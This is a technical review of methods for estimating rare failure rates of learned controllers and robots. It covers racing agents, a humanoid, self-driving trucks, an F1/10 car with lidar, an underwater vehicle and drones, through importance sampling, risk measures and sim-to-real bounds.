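Splitting and the cross-entropy method both need a measure of how close each run came to failing, so they don't work when a run reports only success or failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind avoided this problem by using runs from training, which contain many failures because a network fails often early on. They trained a second network on these runs to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration.

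They tested this on two kinds of agent. One drove a car on random tracks in the racing simulator TORCS and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from a random initial pose and failed if it fell.

To find a failure, the program draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure probability, it draws starting conditions from the original distribution and accepts each with probability √f, where f is the predicted risk. A track with a predicted risk of 1% has a 10% chance of being accepted, and one with a risk of 0.01% has a 1% chance. The program then weights the results to correct for this selection. The square root gives the lowest variance when the same starting conditions can lead to either success or failure.

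| Task | Plain sampling | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 runs | 5 runs | 198 times |
| Driving: estimate the probability | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14 times |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 runs | 33 runs | 3,100 times |
| Humanoid: estimate the probability | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34 times |

The rows for finding a failure give medians over five agents. The gains are much smaller for estimating the failure rate, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure while a search needs to find only one. The estimates are also coarse, since the researchers required them to be within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. Within that margin, a true rate of one in 110,000 could be estimated as anywhere from one in 330,000 to one in 37,000.

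Finding a humanoid failure took 77 hours of computing time with plain sampling and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Training the humanoid itself took fewer than 300,000 runs, so a plain estimate of its failure rate would have needed more runs than the training did.

The researchers used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid saved during training. After 500,000 plain runs spread over all versions, 36 had never failed, so plain sampling could not rank them. With the predictor, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain sampling. The last version saved was not the most reliable. To check the ranking, they ran each version 160,000 times, which took 231 processor-days.

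### Do weaker versions fail in the same places?

The predictor is useful only if the final agent fails in roughly the same conditions as the earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues explain the ideal case with the formula

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

where x stands for the starting conditions and θ for the version of the agent. Suppose an early version crashes in 10% of runs on tracks with hairpins and 1% on tracks without them, and the final version crashes a hundred times less often on both. The predictor still knows that hairpins are ten times as dangerous. It doesn't matter if it gets the overall level wrong, because a common factor cancels out of the estimate.

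The assumption held well enough for the agents in this study. The researchers compared the estimates with 5 million plain runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. If the method had missed a large group of failures, its estimates would have been too low. But few engineers could run this check, since the method is meant to avoid so many plain runs.

The researchers also restarted the agent from the conditions that had made it fail during training. For one of the five humanoids, none of these conditions caused a fall any more, although the agent could still fall from other poses. The same happened with the few suitable tracks in the driving task. The predictor still worked in these cases because it had learned what made a starting condition difficult rather than memorizing specific ones.

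The assumption could fail where training creates new weaknesses, as happened in one area of the Racetrack map Barto-big and in the CARLA driver tested by Terrosi and colleagues. A predictor trained mainly on earlier versions of the controller would probably have rated those conditions as fairly safe, though neither study tested such a predictor.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method can underestimate the risk if the predictor misses dangerous conditions. Their humanoid predictor makes this less likely by assigning higher risk to poses unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside the method and using the plain sampling result if it finds several failures. This takes at most twice the computation of plain sampling alone, but it doesn't prevent underestimates when failures are too rare for plain sampling to find.

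### Two racing policies with the same average

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) compared two published policies for CarRacing, a simple game in which a network drives from images. AttentionAgentRacer scored an average of 903 points (standard deviation 49) and WorldModelRacer 899 (standard deviation 46). The researchers asked how often each would score 150 or less, which means the drive went badly wrong. Only the shape of the track was random, and it was described by 24 numbers.

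Neural bridge sampling also moves towards failures in stages, but without a hard threshold. At stage k, it draws conditions x in proportion to

p₀(x) · exp(−β_k · max(0, f(x) − γ))

where f(x) is the score and γ is the failure limit of 150. At β = 0 this is the original distribution. As β grows, high scores become less and less likely, until nearly all the runs are failures. The program estimates the ratio between each stage and the next and multiplies the ratios to get the failure probability. It also uses gradients, which show how to change a track to lower the score. CarRacing can't provide these because it includes image rendering, so the researchers calculated them from a simpler model fitted to earlier runs. A normalising flow reshapes the distributions so that neighbouring stages overlap more, which makes the ratios more accurate.

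The failure probabilities were about 25 in a million for AttentionAgentRacer and 9.5 in a million for WorldModelRacer. One analysis took 91,000 runs for the first and 101,000 for the second. WorldModelRacer's failures were 2.6 times as rare, but analyzing them took only 11% more runs, whereas plain sampling would need 2.6 times as many. At up to a minute per run, an analysis could take 70 days on one processor core, or less than a day on a 96-core machine.

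The estimates are still rough. Over ten repeated analyses, the relative error was about 48% for AttentionAgentRacer and 35% for WorldModelRacer, so one analysis of each would not reliably show which fails less often. The ranking, however, is well supported by 2 million plain runs, which at the reported rates contained about 50 failures for AttentionAgentRacer and 19 for WorldModelRacer. The approximate formula used earlier for risk ratios gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.5 for the ratio of their failure rates. AttentionAgentRacer had a slightly better average score despite failing more often.

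AttentionAgentRacer also had two distinct types of failure and WorldModelRacer had one, mostly on tracks whose direction or distance from the centre changed sharply between checkpoints. Two networks with the same average can therefore have different weaknesses, and a failure predictor trained on one design might not work for another.

The method did much better on a simulated rocket landing, where 100 random numbers described the wind. The engineers wanted a failure rate below one in 100,000. Sinha and colleagues used 91,000 runs to estimate the failure rate of the stronger of two designs at about 2.3 in 100,000, with a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling would need over 4 million runs to reach the same precision. The weaker design failed ten times as often. Neither met the target, so the engineers had to choose between a larger landing pad and a third, more powerful rocket.

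They also tested a neural controller for MountainCar that other researchers had proved would always score more than 90 points when starting from rest within a certain range of positions. With a small random starting speed, which the proof didn't cover, the controller fell short of that score in about 16 of a million runs.

### Models that generate failures

More recent work often uses diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise, step by step, into something that resembles its training data. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains such a model to generate disturbances, such as a sequence of sensor errors, that make a controller fail. The method runs the simulator with random disturbances, trains the model on those that came closest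 to failure, and uses the model to generate the next batch.

In one test, a simulated spacecraft had to land on a pad despite errors in its measured position and angle. It missed the pad 0.56 times per million ordinary runs, a rate that took 2 billion runs to measure. After the diffusion model was trained with 100,000 runs, 67% of the disturbances it generated caused a miss, and these failures lay close to 88% of the true failures. Adaptive stress testing, the search method used on ACAS X, caused a miss in 91% of runs, but its failures lay close to only 3% of the true ones because it kept finding nearly the same failure.

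Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the approach at a crossroads, where a car controlled by a standard formula met one other car. They trained a separate model for each direction from which the other car could come:

| Other car comes from | Plain runs | Collisions per million plain runs | Diffusion runs with a collision | Cross-entropy runs with a collision | True failures covered by diffusion |
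|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707 million | 1.5 | 21% | 0% | 80% |
| West | 50 million | 22 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 43% |
| East | 11 million | 92 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 78% |
| North | 2.5 million | 757 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 90% |

In the southern case, the cross-entropy method found no failures because it used a bell curve, which did not fit the widely scattered failures. A tester relying on it would have estimated the collision probability as zero. In the western case, the diffusion model missed more than half of the true failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that when one model was trained for all four directions, the common northern failures dominated the training data and the model missed the others.

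The diffusion models in these studies find failures but do not estimate how likely they are. The share of generated runs that crash measures how well the generator works, not how dangerous the car is. To convert that share into a failure probability, testers would need q(x), the chance that the generator produces each disturbance. Diffusion models, unlike normalising flows, do not provide q(x) directly. Both research groups estimated failure probabilities by plain sampling.

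Most of these tests used simple controllers, but Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and large random errors distorted the truck's estimate of its position. Along the road, the errors had a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance. A standard academic driver model crashed in 40% of plain runs, while the commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs over 26 hours. That supports a crash probability below 0.15% at 95% confidence.

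| Method | Runs after training | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing needed far less computation per collision, but its sensor errors were much less likely than the diffusion model's, by a factor with hundreds of zeros if the reported log-probabilities are taken at face value. This may be partly because the error model scores each moment separately. A sensor that misjudges a position in the same direction for several seconds then counts as almost impossible, although real sensors can do that. The icy patches on the Racetrack raised the same problem.

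The diffusion model caused nine collisions. Warner and colleagues found that in four of them the truck could no longer have braked in time, and attribute the other five to the planner. They also grouped the collisions from adaptive stress testing and found three typical patterns of error along the road. When they fed these patterns back into the simulator, the truck crashed again, which gives engineers a repeatable test for a corrected version. Warner and colleagues don't estimate how often the truck would crash in traffic.

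*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing in industry, recommends estimating rare crashes with subset simulation, a method closely related to multilevel splitting. Practitioners consulted for the review said they already use similar techniques, but that these become hard to use when a scenario has many variables.

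## A small racing car: from simulator to real hallway

Almost all the failure rates so far come from simulators, but researchers at the University of Pennsylvania also tested one small racing car in a real hallway. Engineers call the difference between a simulated result and the real one the reality gap, or sim-to-real gap. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), it can arise from sensor readings, from models of other road users, or from the vehicle's dynamics and timing. For this car, the gap came mostly from the laser scanner.

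### The car and its network

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale car for autonomous racing competitions and can reach 40 miles per hour. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) kept the throttle constant, which limited the car to about 2.4 metres per second, and used a neural network to steer. The track is a square of hallways with 90-degree right turns.

The network's only input comes from a lidar scanner. A full scan has 1,081 laser rays spread over 270 degrees, but the researchers used only 21, 41 or 61 of them. Ten times per second, the network turns the measured distances into a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees. It has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons.

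The researchers trained the networks in a simulator by reinforcement learning. The car earned 10 points for every step without a crash, lost 100 for a crash, and lost a few for steering sharply on the straights. Twelve networks used 21 rays, six trained with an algorithm called DDPG and six with its successor, TD3. Four more networks used 41 or 61 rays.

### What the proofs covered

The researchers first tried to prove the networks safe with Verisig, an exhaustive verification tool. The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide and drove for seven seconds, long enough to get round the first turn. It had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. Verisig divided the strip into pieces 0.1 to 0.5 cm wide and calculated all the positions the car could reach from each piece.

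| Rays | Neurons per layer | Result | Processor time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 64 | 5 of 6 networks proved safe | 53 to 115 hours |
| 21 | 128 | 5 of 6 networks proved safe | 151 to 466 hours |
| 41 | 64 | 98 of 100 pieces finished | about 330 hours |
| 41 | 128 | No proof | |
| 61 | 64 and 128 | No proof | |

Each time is the reported average per piece multiplied by the number of pieces. The pieces are independent, so a computer with many cores can work on them in parallel.

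The network accounted for only 5% to 20% of this time, and the car and its lidar accounted for most of it. Near a corner, a ray may hit one wall or another depending on the car's exact position, and Verisig has to follow each combination separately. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Rays almost parallel to a wall are also difficult. If the wall is 0.75 metres away and the ray meets it at 10 degrees, the scanner measures 4.32 metres. At 9 degrees it measures 4.79 metres, so an uncertainty of one degree in the car's direction becomes an uncertainty of almost half a metre in the network's input.

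### Ten runs per network in a real hallway

The researchers then drove the twelve 21-ray networks in a real hallway with the same dimensions. Each network made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with nothing covered. When a laser ray bounces off a reflective surface, the scanner may report no obstacle in that direction.

| Training algorithm | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, nothing covered |
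|---|---|---|
| DDPG (6 networks) | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| TD3 (6 networks) | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Verisig had proved one DDPG network safe, but that network hit a wall in all ten runs in the uncovered hallway. The proof was correct, but it assumed that every scanner ray would return.

With the surfaces covered, the ten proved networks were safe in 90 of 100 runs, and the two without a proof were safe in 19 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the real hallway resembles the model, but their data support only the weaker claim that the simulator was a fairly good model of that hallway. Having a proof made no visible difference. Ten runs are also too few to estimate any single network's success rate precisely, since nine safe runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 55% to 99.7%.

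Once they knew the cause, the researchers reproduced the crashes in the simulator by removing five random rays around the turn. Four networks then drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the uncovered hallway, the same four had driven safely in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. The researchers also tried training networks with these faults in the simulator, but the training algorithms could not produce a network that coped with them. They suggest trying other designs, such as networks with a memory of earlier scans.

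Others have since used the same car to work on the lidar problem. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tests a safety monitor on one of these networks with three or five rays missing. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), Geng, Waite and colleagues avoid modelling the lidar. Their network estimates the car's state from the scan, and a conventional controller steers. They use recorded runs to bound the estimation error at a chosen confidence level, then give that bound to an exhaustive tool. Because reflections depend on the car's position and heading, they calculate a separate bound for each region, which keeps most of the bounds tight.

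### Measuring how badly a run fails

Sampling can handle faulty rays more easily than a proof can, because the simulator only has to generate them. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, did this for the F1/10. They also recorded more than success or failure. If d(t) is the distance to the nearest wall at time t and the car must stay 0.3 metres away, the robustness value of a run is

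ρ = min over t of [ d(t) − 0.3 ]

A run with ρ = 0.2 always had at least 20 cm to spare, while one with ρ = −0.05 came 5 cm too close at its worst moment.

To compare controllers, the researchers treat Z = −ρ as a cost, so positive values mean a violation. There are several ways to turn the costs of many runs into one number:

- The expected value is the average cost over all runs.
- The value-at-risk (VaR) at level β is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least β. At β = 0.9, at most a tenth of runs cost more than this.
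- The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level β is the average cost of the worst 1 − β of runs, here the worst tenth.

Suppose two controllers each break the 0.3-metre rule in 5% of runs. In those runs, controller A comes 2 cm too close, while controller B hits the wall.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of runs | 20 cm to spare | 25 cm to spare |
| 15% of runs | 10 cm to spare | 12 cm to spare |
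| 5% of runs | 2 cm too close | 30 cm too close |
| Expected cost | −17.4 cm | −20.3 cm |
| VaR at 0.9 | −10 cm | −12 cm |
| CVaR at 0.9 | −4 cm | +9 cm |

The failure rate cannot separate the two controllers. The expected cost and the VaR both favour B, because B usually keeps further from the wall. Only the CVaR takes the collisions into account and favours A. (At β = 0.96 the VaR would favour A too, since it would then fall within the worst 5%.)

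These numbers need a margin for sampling error, like any other estimate. For an upper bound on the VaR that holds with confidence 1 − δ, Cleaveland and colleagues sort the costs of N runs and read off a higher level than β, namely

β + √( ln(π²N² / 3δ) / 2N )

With 50,000 runs and 95% confidence, this means using the 91.6th percentile instead of the 90th. The bound on the CVaR also requires a known limit on how bad a run can be. With 50,000 runs, the bound is in effect calculated as if an extra 0.55% of runs reached that limit.

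### Which controller was safest?

The researchers trained six new networks with 21 rays and tested each with three models of the lidar. The first returned the correct distances with a little random noise, as in training. The second removed five randomly chosen rays for the whole run. The third was a generative adversarial network, a type of network that learns to imitate recorded data, and it had learned from real scans in the hallway. Each controller made 50,000 runs with each model, 900,000 in total. The table gives the upper bounds at β = 0.9 and 95% confidence, in centimetres:

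| Controller | Ideal lidar, CVaR | Missing rays, VaR | Missing rays, CVaR | Learned lidar, VaR | Learned lidar, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **−8.0** | 11.1 | 15.2 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| 2 | −4.4 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
| 3 | −3.0 | 16.5 | 20.1 | 11.9 | 18.4 |
| 4 | −7.9 | **2.6** | 10.6 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| 5 | −5.6 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| 6 | −4.4 | 3.0 | **7.8** | **5.5** | **10.3** |

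An engineer who tested only with the ideal lidar would have picked controller 1, which was one of the two worst with the learned lidar. With missing rays, controller 4 had the lowest VaR and controller 6 had the lowest CVaR. With the learned lidar, controller 6 was the best and controller 4 was fourth. In this case, CVaR under the crude missing-ray model was a better predictor than VaR of how controllers ranked under the more realistic learned model, but six controllers are too few to generalize from.

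Choosing the best controller did not make the car safe. All the values for the learned lidar are positive, so even controller 6 broke the distance rule in more than 8% of runs.

The learned lidar is only a model, and Cleaveland and colleagues did not measure these risks on the real car. They did check the model by comparing the steering commands the controllers gave on its scans with those they gave on real scans. For all six controllers, the learned lidar led to commands much closer to the real ones than the other two models did. But the comparison used only the first three seconds of each real run, when the car was still on the straight, so it provides little evidence of the model's accuracy near the turn. Even on the straight, controller 5's commands on learned scans clearly differed from its commands on real scans.

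### An underwater vehicle

The same study includes an underwater vehicle that follows a seafloor pipeline and inspects it with sonar. The sonar works best within a certain range of distances, so the specification requires the vehicle to return to that range within a fixed time whenever it leaves. The controller receives the vehicle's distance and direction relative to the pipeline and chooses a new heading.

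The available physics simulator was detailed but too slow for training, so the researchers fitted a simpler, partly linear model to its data and trained four small networks on that. The networks, labelled 10, 15, 30 and 50, differed in the range of distances that training rewarded. Each made 5,000 three-minute runs in the simpler model and 300 in the physics simulator.

| Controller | Simple model, VaR | Physics simulator, VaR | Simple model, CVaR | Physics simulator, CVaR |
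|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **−10.1** | −7.9 | −7.0 | −4.4 |
| 15 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 13.1 |
| 30 | −8.3 | −6.0 | −5.3 | 8.8 |
| 50 | −10.1 | **−8.4** | **−7.4** | **−5.5** |

The simple model was a good guide to how the controllers ranked, but not to whether they were safe. Controller 50 ranked first by CVaR in both simulators, and controllers 10 and 50 had almost the same VaR in the simple model. Controller 30's CVaR was well below zero in the simple model but far above zero in the physics simulator.

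The values for the physics simulator may not have the stated 95% confidence. With 300 runs, the formula for the VaR requires the 106th percentile, which doesn't exist. The formula gives a usable result only with about 890 runs or more, so the researchers must have calculated these values another way.

### Bounding the added risk

Cleaveland and colleagues also asked whether a simulator result could guarantee something about the real system. They call the increase in risk from one system to the other the risk verification gap. Imagine the same run in both systems, with the same start and the same random disturbances. If the two paths are never more than Δ apart, the car in the second system can come at most Δ closer to the wall. The robustness value therefore falls by at most Δ, and for VaR, CVaR and the expected value alike,

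risk in the real system ≤ risk in the simulator + Δ

The difficulty is finding Δ. One way is to assume that the plant, the sensor and the network are all Lipschitz continuous, which means that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple. The distance between the two paths then obeys

Δ(t + 1) ≤ L · Δ(t) + e

where L combines these multiples and e is the new error that different noise can add in each step. If L is 1.1 and e is 1 mm, the bound grows to 7.9 metres after the 70 steps of a seven-second run. Lidar also breaks the assumption, because the measured distance jumps when a ray passes the inside corner of a turn. A stronger assumption, incremental input-to-state stability, keeps Δ from growing with time. It requires a controlled system in which the effects of a disturbance stay limited, and many learned controllers may not provide that.

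The researchers instead measured the distance between paired runs, using the same starting conditions in both systems. They made 5,000 pairs for the car, comparing missing rays with the learned lidar, and 300 pairs for the underwater vehicle. They could then add either the largest difference found or the risk measure of the differences:

| Controller and measure | Risk in simpler system | Bound from largest difference | Bound from risk of differences | Measured risk |
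|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 6, VaR | 0.03 | 2.84 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Car 6, CVaR | 0.08 | 2.89 | 1.63 | 0.10 |
| Underwater 50, VaR | −10.1 | 14.9 | 5.7 | −8.4 |
| Underwater 50, CVaR | −7.4 | 17.6 | 16.2 | −5.5 |

The researchers describe the bounds as a bit larger than the measured risks, but for the car even the better bounds are about 15 times as large. If the car still had to stay 0.3 metres from the wall, hitting the wall would break that rule by only 0.3 metres, so a bound of 0.81 metres rules out nothing. For the underwater vehicle, the bounds could not confirm that controller 50 was safe, although its measured risk was well below zero.

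The proof of the two VaR bounds that use the risk of the differences also has a gap. It adds two risks, which is valid only for measures where the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. This holds for CVaR but not for VaR. Suppose two kinds of error each add one metre in 6% of runs, but never in the same run. At β = 0.9, the VaR of each is zero, but their sum is one metre in 12% of runs, so its VaR is one metre.

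A more basic problem with paired runs is that nobody can exactly replay the noise of a real hallway, though two simulators can share the same random draws. As Cleaveland and colleagues point out, an engineer with enough real runs to measure the differences could also use them to estimate the real risk directly.

Later methods try to tighten the bound by letting it vary. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a network to bound the difference between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator, so the bound can be small where the two agree. They tried it on a pendulum and a small wheeled robot. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* extends its guarantee to the whole state space with a stated probability, but the size of the bound again depends on Lipschitz constants.

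### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Since 2025, several groups have worked on a more modest goal. They accept that someone has to run real trials and use simulation to reduce the number. SureSim, which Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) present in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, repeats each real trial in simulation and adds many trials that are only simulated. Its simplest version estimates real performance as

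average of the extra simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 extra simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 42 times in simulation and 37 times in reality. The correction is (37 − 42)/50, or −10 percentage points, so the estimate is 70%. The real trials alone would give 74%, but those 50 appear to have been slightly easier than average, since the robot succeeded in 84% of their simulated copies.

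How much this helps depends on ρ, which in this field stands for the correlation between real and simulated results rather than for robustness. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a similar estimate but scale the simulated results by the best factor. With n pairs and k extra simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to

1 − ρ² · k / (k + n)

times its value without simulation. Even with unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance. The results of the two studies show the same dependence:

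| System | Correlation | Real tests | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 0.995 | 138 | As precise as 807 real tests alone |
| Robot arm, network trained on one task | 0.72 | 60 | About 25% fewer real tests |
| Robot arm, general-purpose model | 0.59 | 60 | About 20% fewer real tests |
| Four-legged robot, speed error | 0.07 | 200 | Almost none |
| Robot arm, general-purpose model, easier positions | −0.05 | 60 | None |

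The car's correlation was so high because the simulator reconstructed the same drives that had produced the real results. A tester who invents new simulated scenarios can't count on a correlation that high. In the second row, each of the 60 tests consisted of five attempts with one object, averaged into a single score.

SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials if the tester picks the real trials at random from the conditions of interest and the scores have known limits. Sim2Val's intervals are only approximate because they rely on a variance estimated from the same data. Badithela and colleagues tested Sim2Val with one simulator standing in for reality, and in some cases its intervals missed the true value more often than they should have.

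Pairing is often impossible, because nobody knows the exact starting conditions of a real trial. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the real result from any available related data, then corrects its predictions with real trials. For a robot arm that stacks blocks, the data were 5,000 simulated attempts, 100 real ones and 200 photographs of starting positions that the robot never attempted. In two driving studies, the variance fell by 15% to 38%, but these studies used simulated or replayed drives in place of real driving. X4Val's intervals are also approximate.

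Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, need neither pairs nor an accurate simulator. Their method tests every possible success rate μ by placing imaginary bets against it. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. After each real trial with result y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the program multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(y − μ)

where the simulators' predictions determine the stake λ before the trial. If μ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The program can therefore discard any μ against which the wealth has reached 20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval.

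For μ = 0.5, if the simulators predict a success rate of 75%, the best stake is 1 and each success multiplies the wealth by 1.5. Eight successes in a row are then enough to rule out 0.5. If the simulators predict 90%, the best stake is 1.6, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.8, and six in a row are enough, but a failure cuts the wealth to a fifth instead of a half. Inaccurate simulators lead to losing bets, which widen the interval but don't invalidate it. The tester may also check the result after every trial and stop at any time, which would invalidate most of the other intervals in these studies.

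On synthetic data and three real robots, the intervals were on average about half as wide as those of nine other methods. They were about a third narrower with 30 or fewer trials, and only about a tenth narrower with ten or fewer. The average includes some weak methods, so the gain over the best of the nine is smaller.

None of these four studies used the F1/10, and all four estimate averages. Luo and colleagues list tail measures such as CVaR as future work for Sim2Val. For the racing car, CVaR was the measure that identified the right controller when calculated with the crude fault model.

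## Drones: guarantees for flights through unseen obstacle fields

The F1/10 tests varied the lidar errors but kept the same hallway. A drone flying through woods or warehouses meets a new arrangement of obstacles on every flight, and its designers can train it on only some of them. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018), from Anirudha Majumdar's group at Princeton University, introduced a way to calculate from the training an upper limit on how badly the drone will do on average in obstacle fields it has never seen. The method is named after a branch of learning theory, in which PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the limit holds with a stated confidence and includes a margin.

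### How the limit works

The method assumes that the training fields and all future fields come from the same probability distribution. This distribution can be unknown, but the training fields must be independent random draws from it. Each flight gets a penalty between 0 and 1. If the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0 for a clean flight, the average penalty is the failure rate.

Like the score of the best of ten saved networks, the average cost in the training fields is usually too optimistic. PAC-Bayes theory corrects for this with a penalty:

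1. Before looking at the training fields, the designers choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies, called the prior. They might take 50 policies and give each the same probability.
2. They simulate these policies in N training fields and record the costs.
3. They choose a second distribution P, called the posterior, which gives more probability to policies with low costs.
4. They measure how far P has moved from P₀ with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of P(i) · ln(P(i)/P₀(i)) over all policies i.
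5. They add a penalty that grows with this divergence. With confidence of at least 1 − κ,

expected cost in new fields ≤ average cost in training fields + √( [KL + ln(2√N/κ)] / 2N )

Before each flight, the drone draws a policy at random from P. Both average costs in the formula include these draws.

If P equals P₀, the divergence is zero, because the training fields had no influence on the choice. If P puts all its probability on one of 50 equally likely policies, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. Suppose all 50 policies together have an average training cost of 24%, the ten best 19%, and the best one 18.5%. At 99% confidence, the limits are:

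| Posterior | KL | Training cost | Limit with 1,000 fields | Limit with 4,000 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 policies equally | 0 | 24% | 30.6% | 27.4% |
| Ten best equally | 1.61 | 19% | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Best one only | 3.91 | 18.5% | 26.5% | 22.6% |

With 1,000 fields, the best policy's small lead could easily be luck, and the designers get a smaller limit by spreading the probability over ten policies. They can rely on the best one when they have 4,000 fields. Training means searching for the P with the smallest limit.

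### A quadrotor among cylinders

In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) applied the method to a neural network. A simulated quadrotor had 12 seconds to fly through a tunnel full of cylinders with random sizes, positions and angles. Its depth camera measured distances on a 50 by 50 grid. The policy used these distances to choose one of 25 short, precomputed manoeuvres, flew it, and chose again. To score each manoeuvre, it added the output of a fixed rule that favours the most open direction to the output of a network with 13,943 learned parameters.

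The choice of prior matters a great deal for a network because most random settings of its parameters make the drone fly badly, and the posterior would have to move very far from a prior spread over all of them. Veer and Majumdar therefore trained the prior first, on 480 separate fields, which took about 22 hours on a cloud computer. They drew 50 networks from it, gave them equal probability, and used up to 4,000 further fields to choose the posterior. The limit remains valid because the prior did not depend on those further fields. Simulating all 50 networks took between 7 and 27 minutes on a desktop computer, and finding the best posterior took about a second.

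They used a variant of the formula that gives a lower limit whenever the result is below 25%. If C is the training cost and R is the expression under the square root above, the variant is

(√(C + R) + √R)²

For the ten best policies in the example, it lowers the limit with 4,000 fields from 22.7% to 22.5%. To check the limits, Veer and Majumdar also flew the finished policies through 5,000 new fields:

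| Training fields | Limit on average cost, 99% confidence | Measured in 5,000 new fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.0% | 18.3% |
| 2,000 | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| 4,000 | 21.6% | 18.4% |

The extra fields tightened the guarantee but did not make the drone fly better.

These percentages measure the average share of flight time lost to crashes, not the share of flights that crash. The cost of a flight was 1 − t/T, where t is the time of the collision and T is 12 seconds, so a crash after six seconds cost 0.5. Veer and Majumdar interpret the last limit as a guarantee that the drone will on average get through 78% of unseen courses, but the limit would guarantee that success rate only if every crash happened at the very start. If crashes happened halfway through the flight on average, a cost of 18.4% would mean that 37% of flights crashed. The theory also allows a cost of 1 for any collision, which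 would have given a limit on the crash probability.

### When a test on fresh fields is better

In an ordinary held-out test, engineers run the finished policy in fresh fields, so they need no penalty for having chosen it. If n fresh runs have an average cost of C, the expected cost is at most

C + √( ln(1/κ) / 2n )

with confidence 1 − κ. PAC-Bayes uses every field twice, once to choose the policy and once to support the guarantee, and the penalty is the price of this.

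For the simulated quadrotor, a held-out test would probably have given a tighter limit. The posterior chosen with 1,000 fields flew as well as the one chosen with 4,000. If Veer and Majumdar had tested the first posterior on the other 3,000 fields, an average cost of 18.3% would have supported a limit of 21.1%, slightly below their 21.6%. Simulated fields are also easy to generate, and the 5,000 they used as a check support a limit of 20.6% on their own.

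PAC-Bayes does better when fields are scarce. Majumdar and colleagues simulated a ground robot that steered by a simple formula with 50 possible settings. With only 100 training fields, they could guarantee a collision rate of at most 17.8% at 99% confidence. The rate measured in 100,000 new fields was 8.7%. If they had instead kept 50 of the 100 fields for testing and seen four collisions, the Clopper-Pearson limit would have been about 21.5%, and they would have had only half as many fields for choosing the settings. This difference matters if each field is a scan of a real building, or if each run needs a real robot.

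The penalty can also improve the policy by reducing overfitting to the training examples. In the same work, a robot arm trained with the penalty picked up 82% of 1,000 new objects, compared with 78% for one trained without it. This is only modest evidence, because the comparison covers one policy of each kind.

### Twenty real flights

Majumdar and colleagues tested their method on a 75-gram drone, the Parrot Swing, in a netted area of 7 by 18 metres. The drone flew at 2 metres per second for five seconds and had to avoid the net and several large cylinders, then land safely. The controller, trained on 1,000 simulated obstacle fields, had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% at 99% confidence. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

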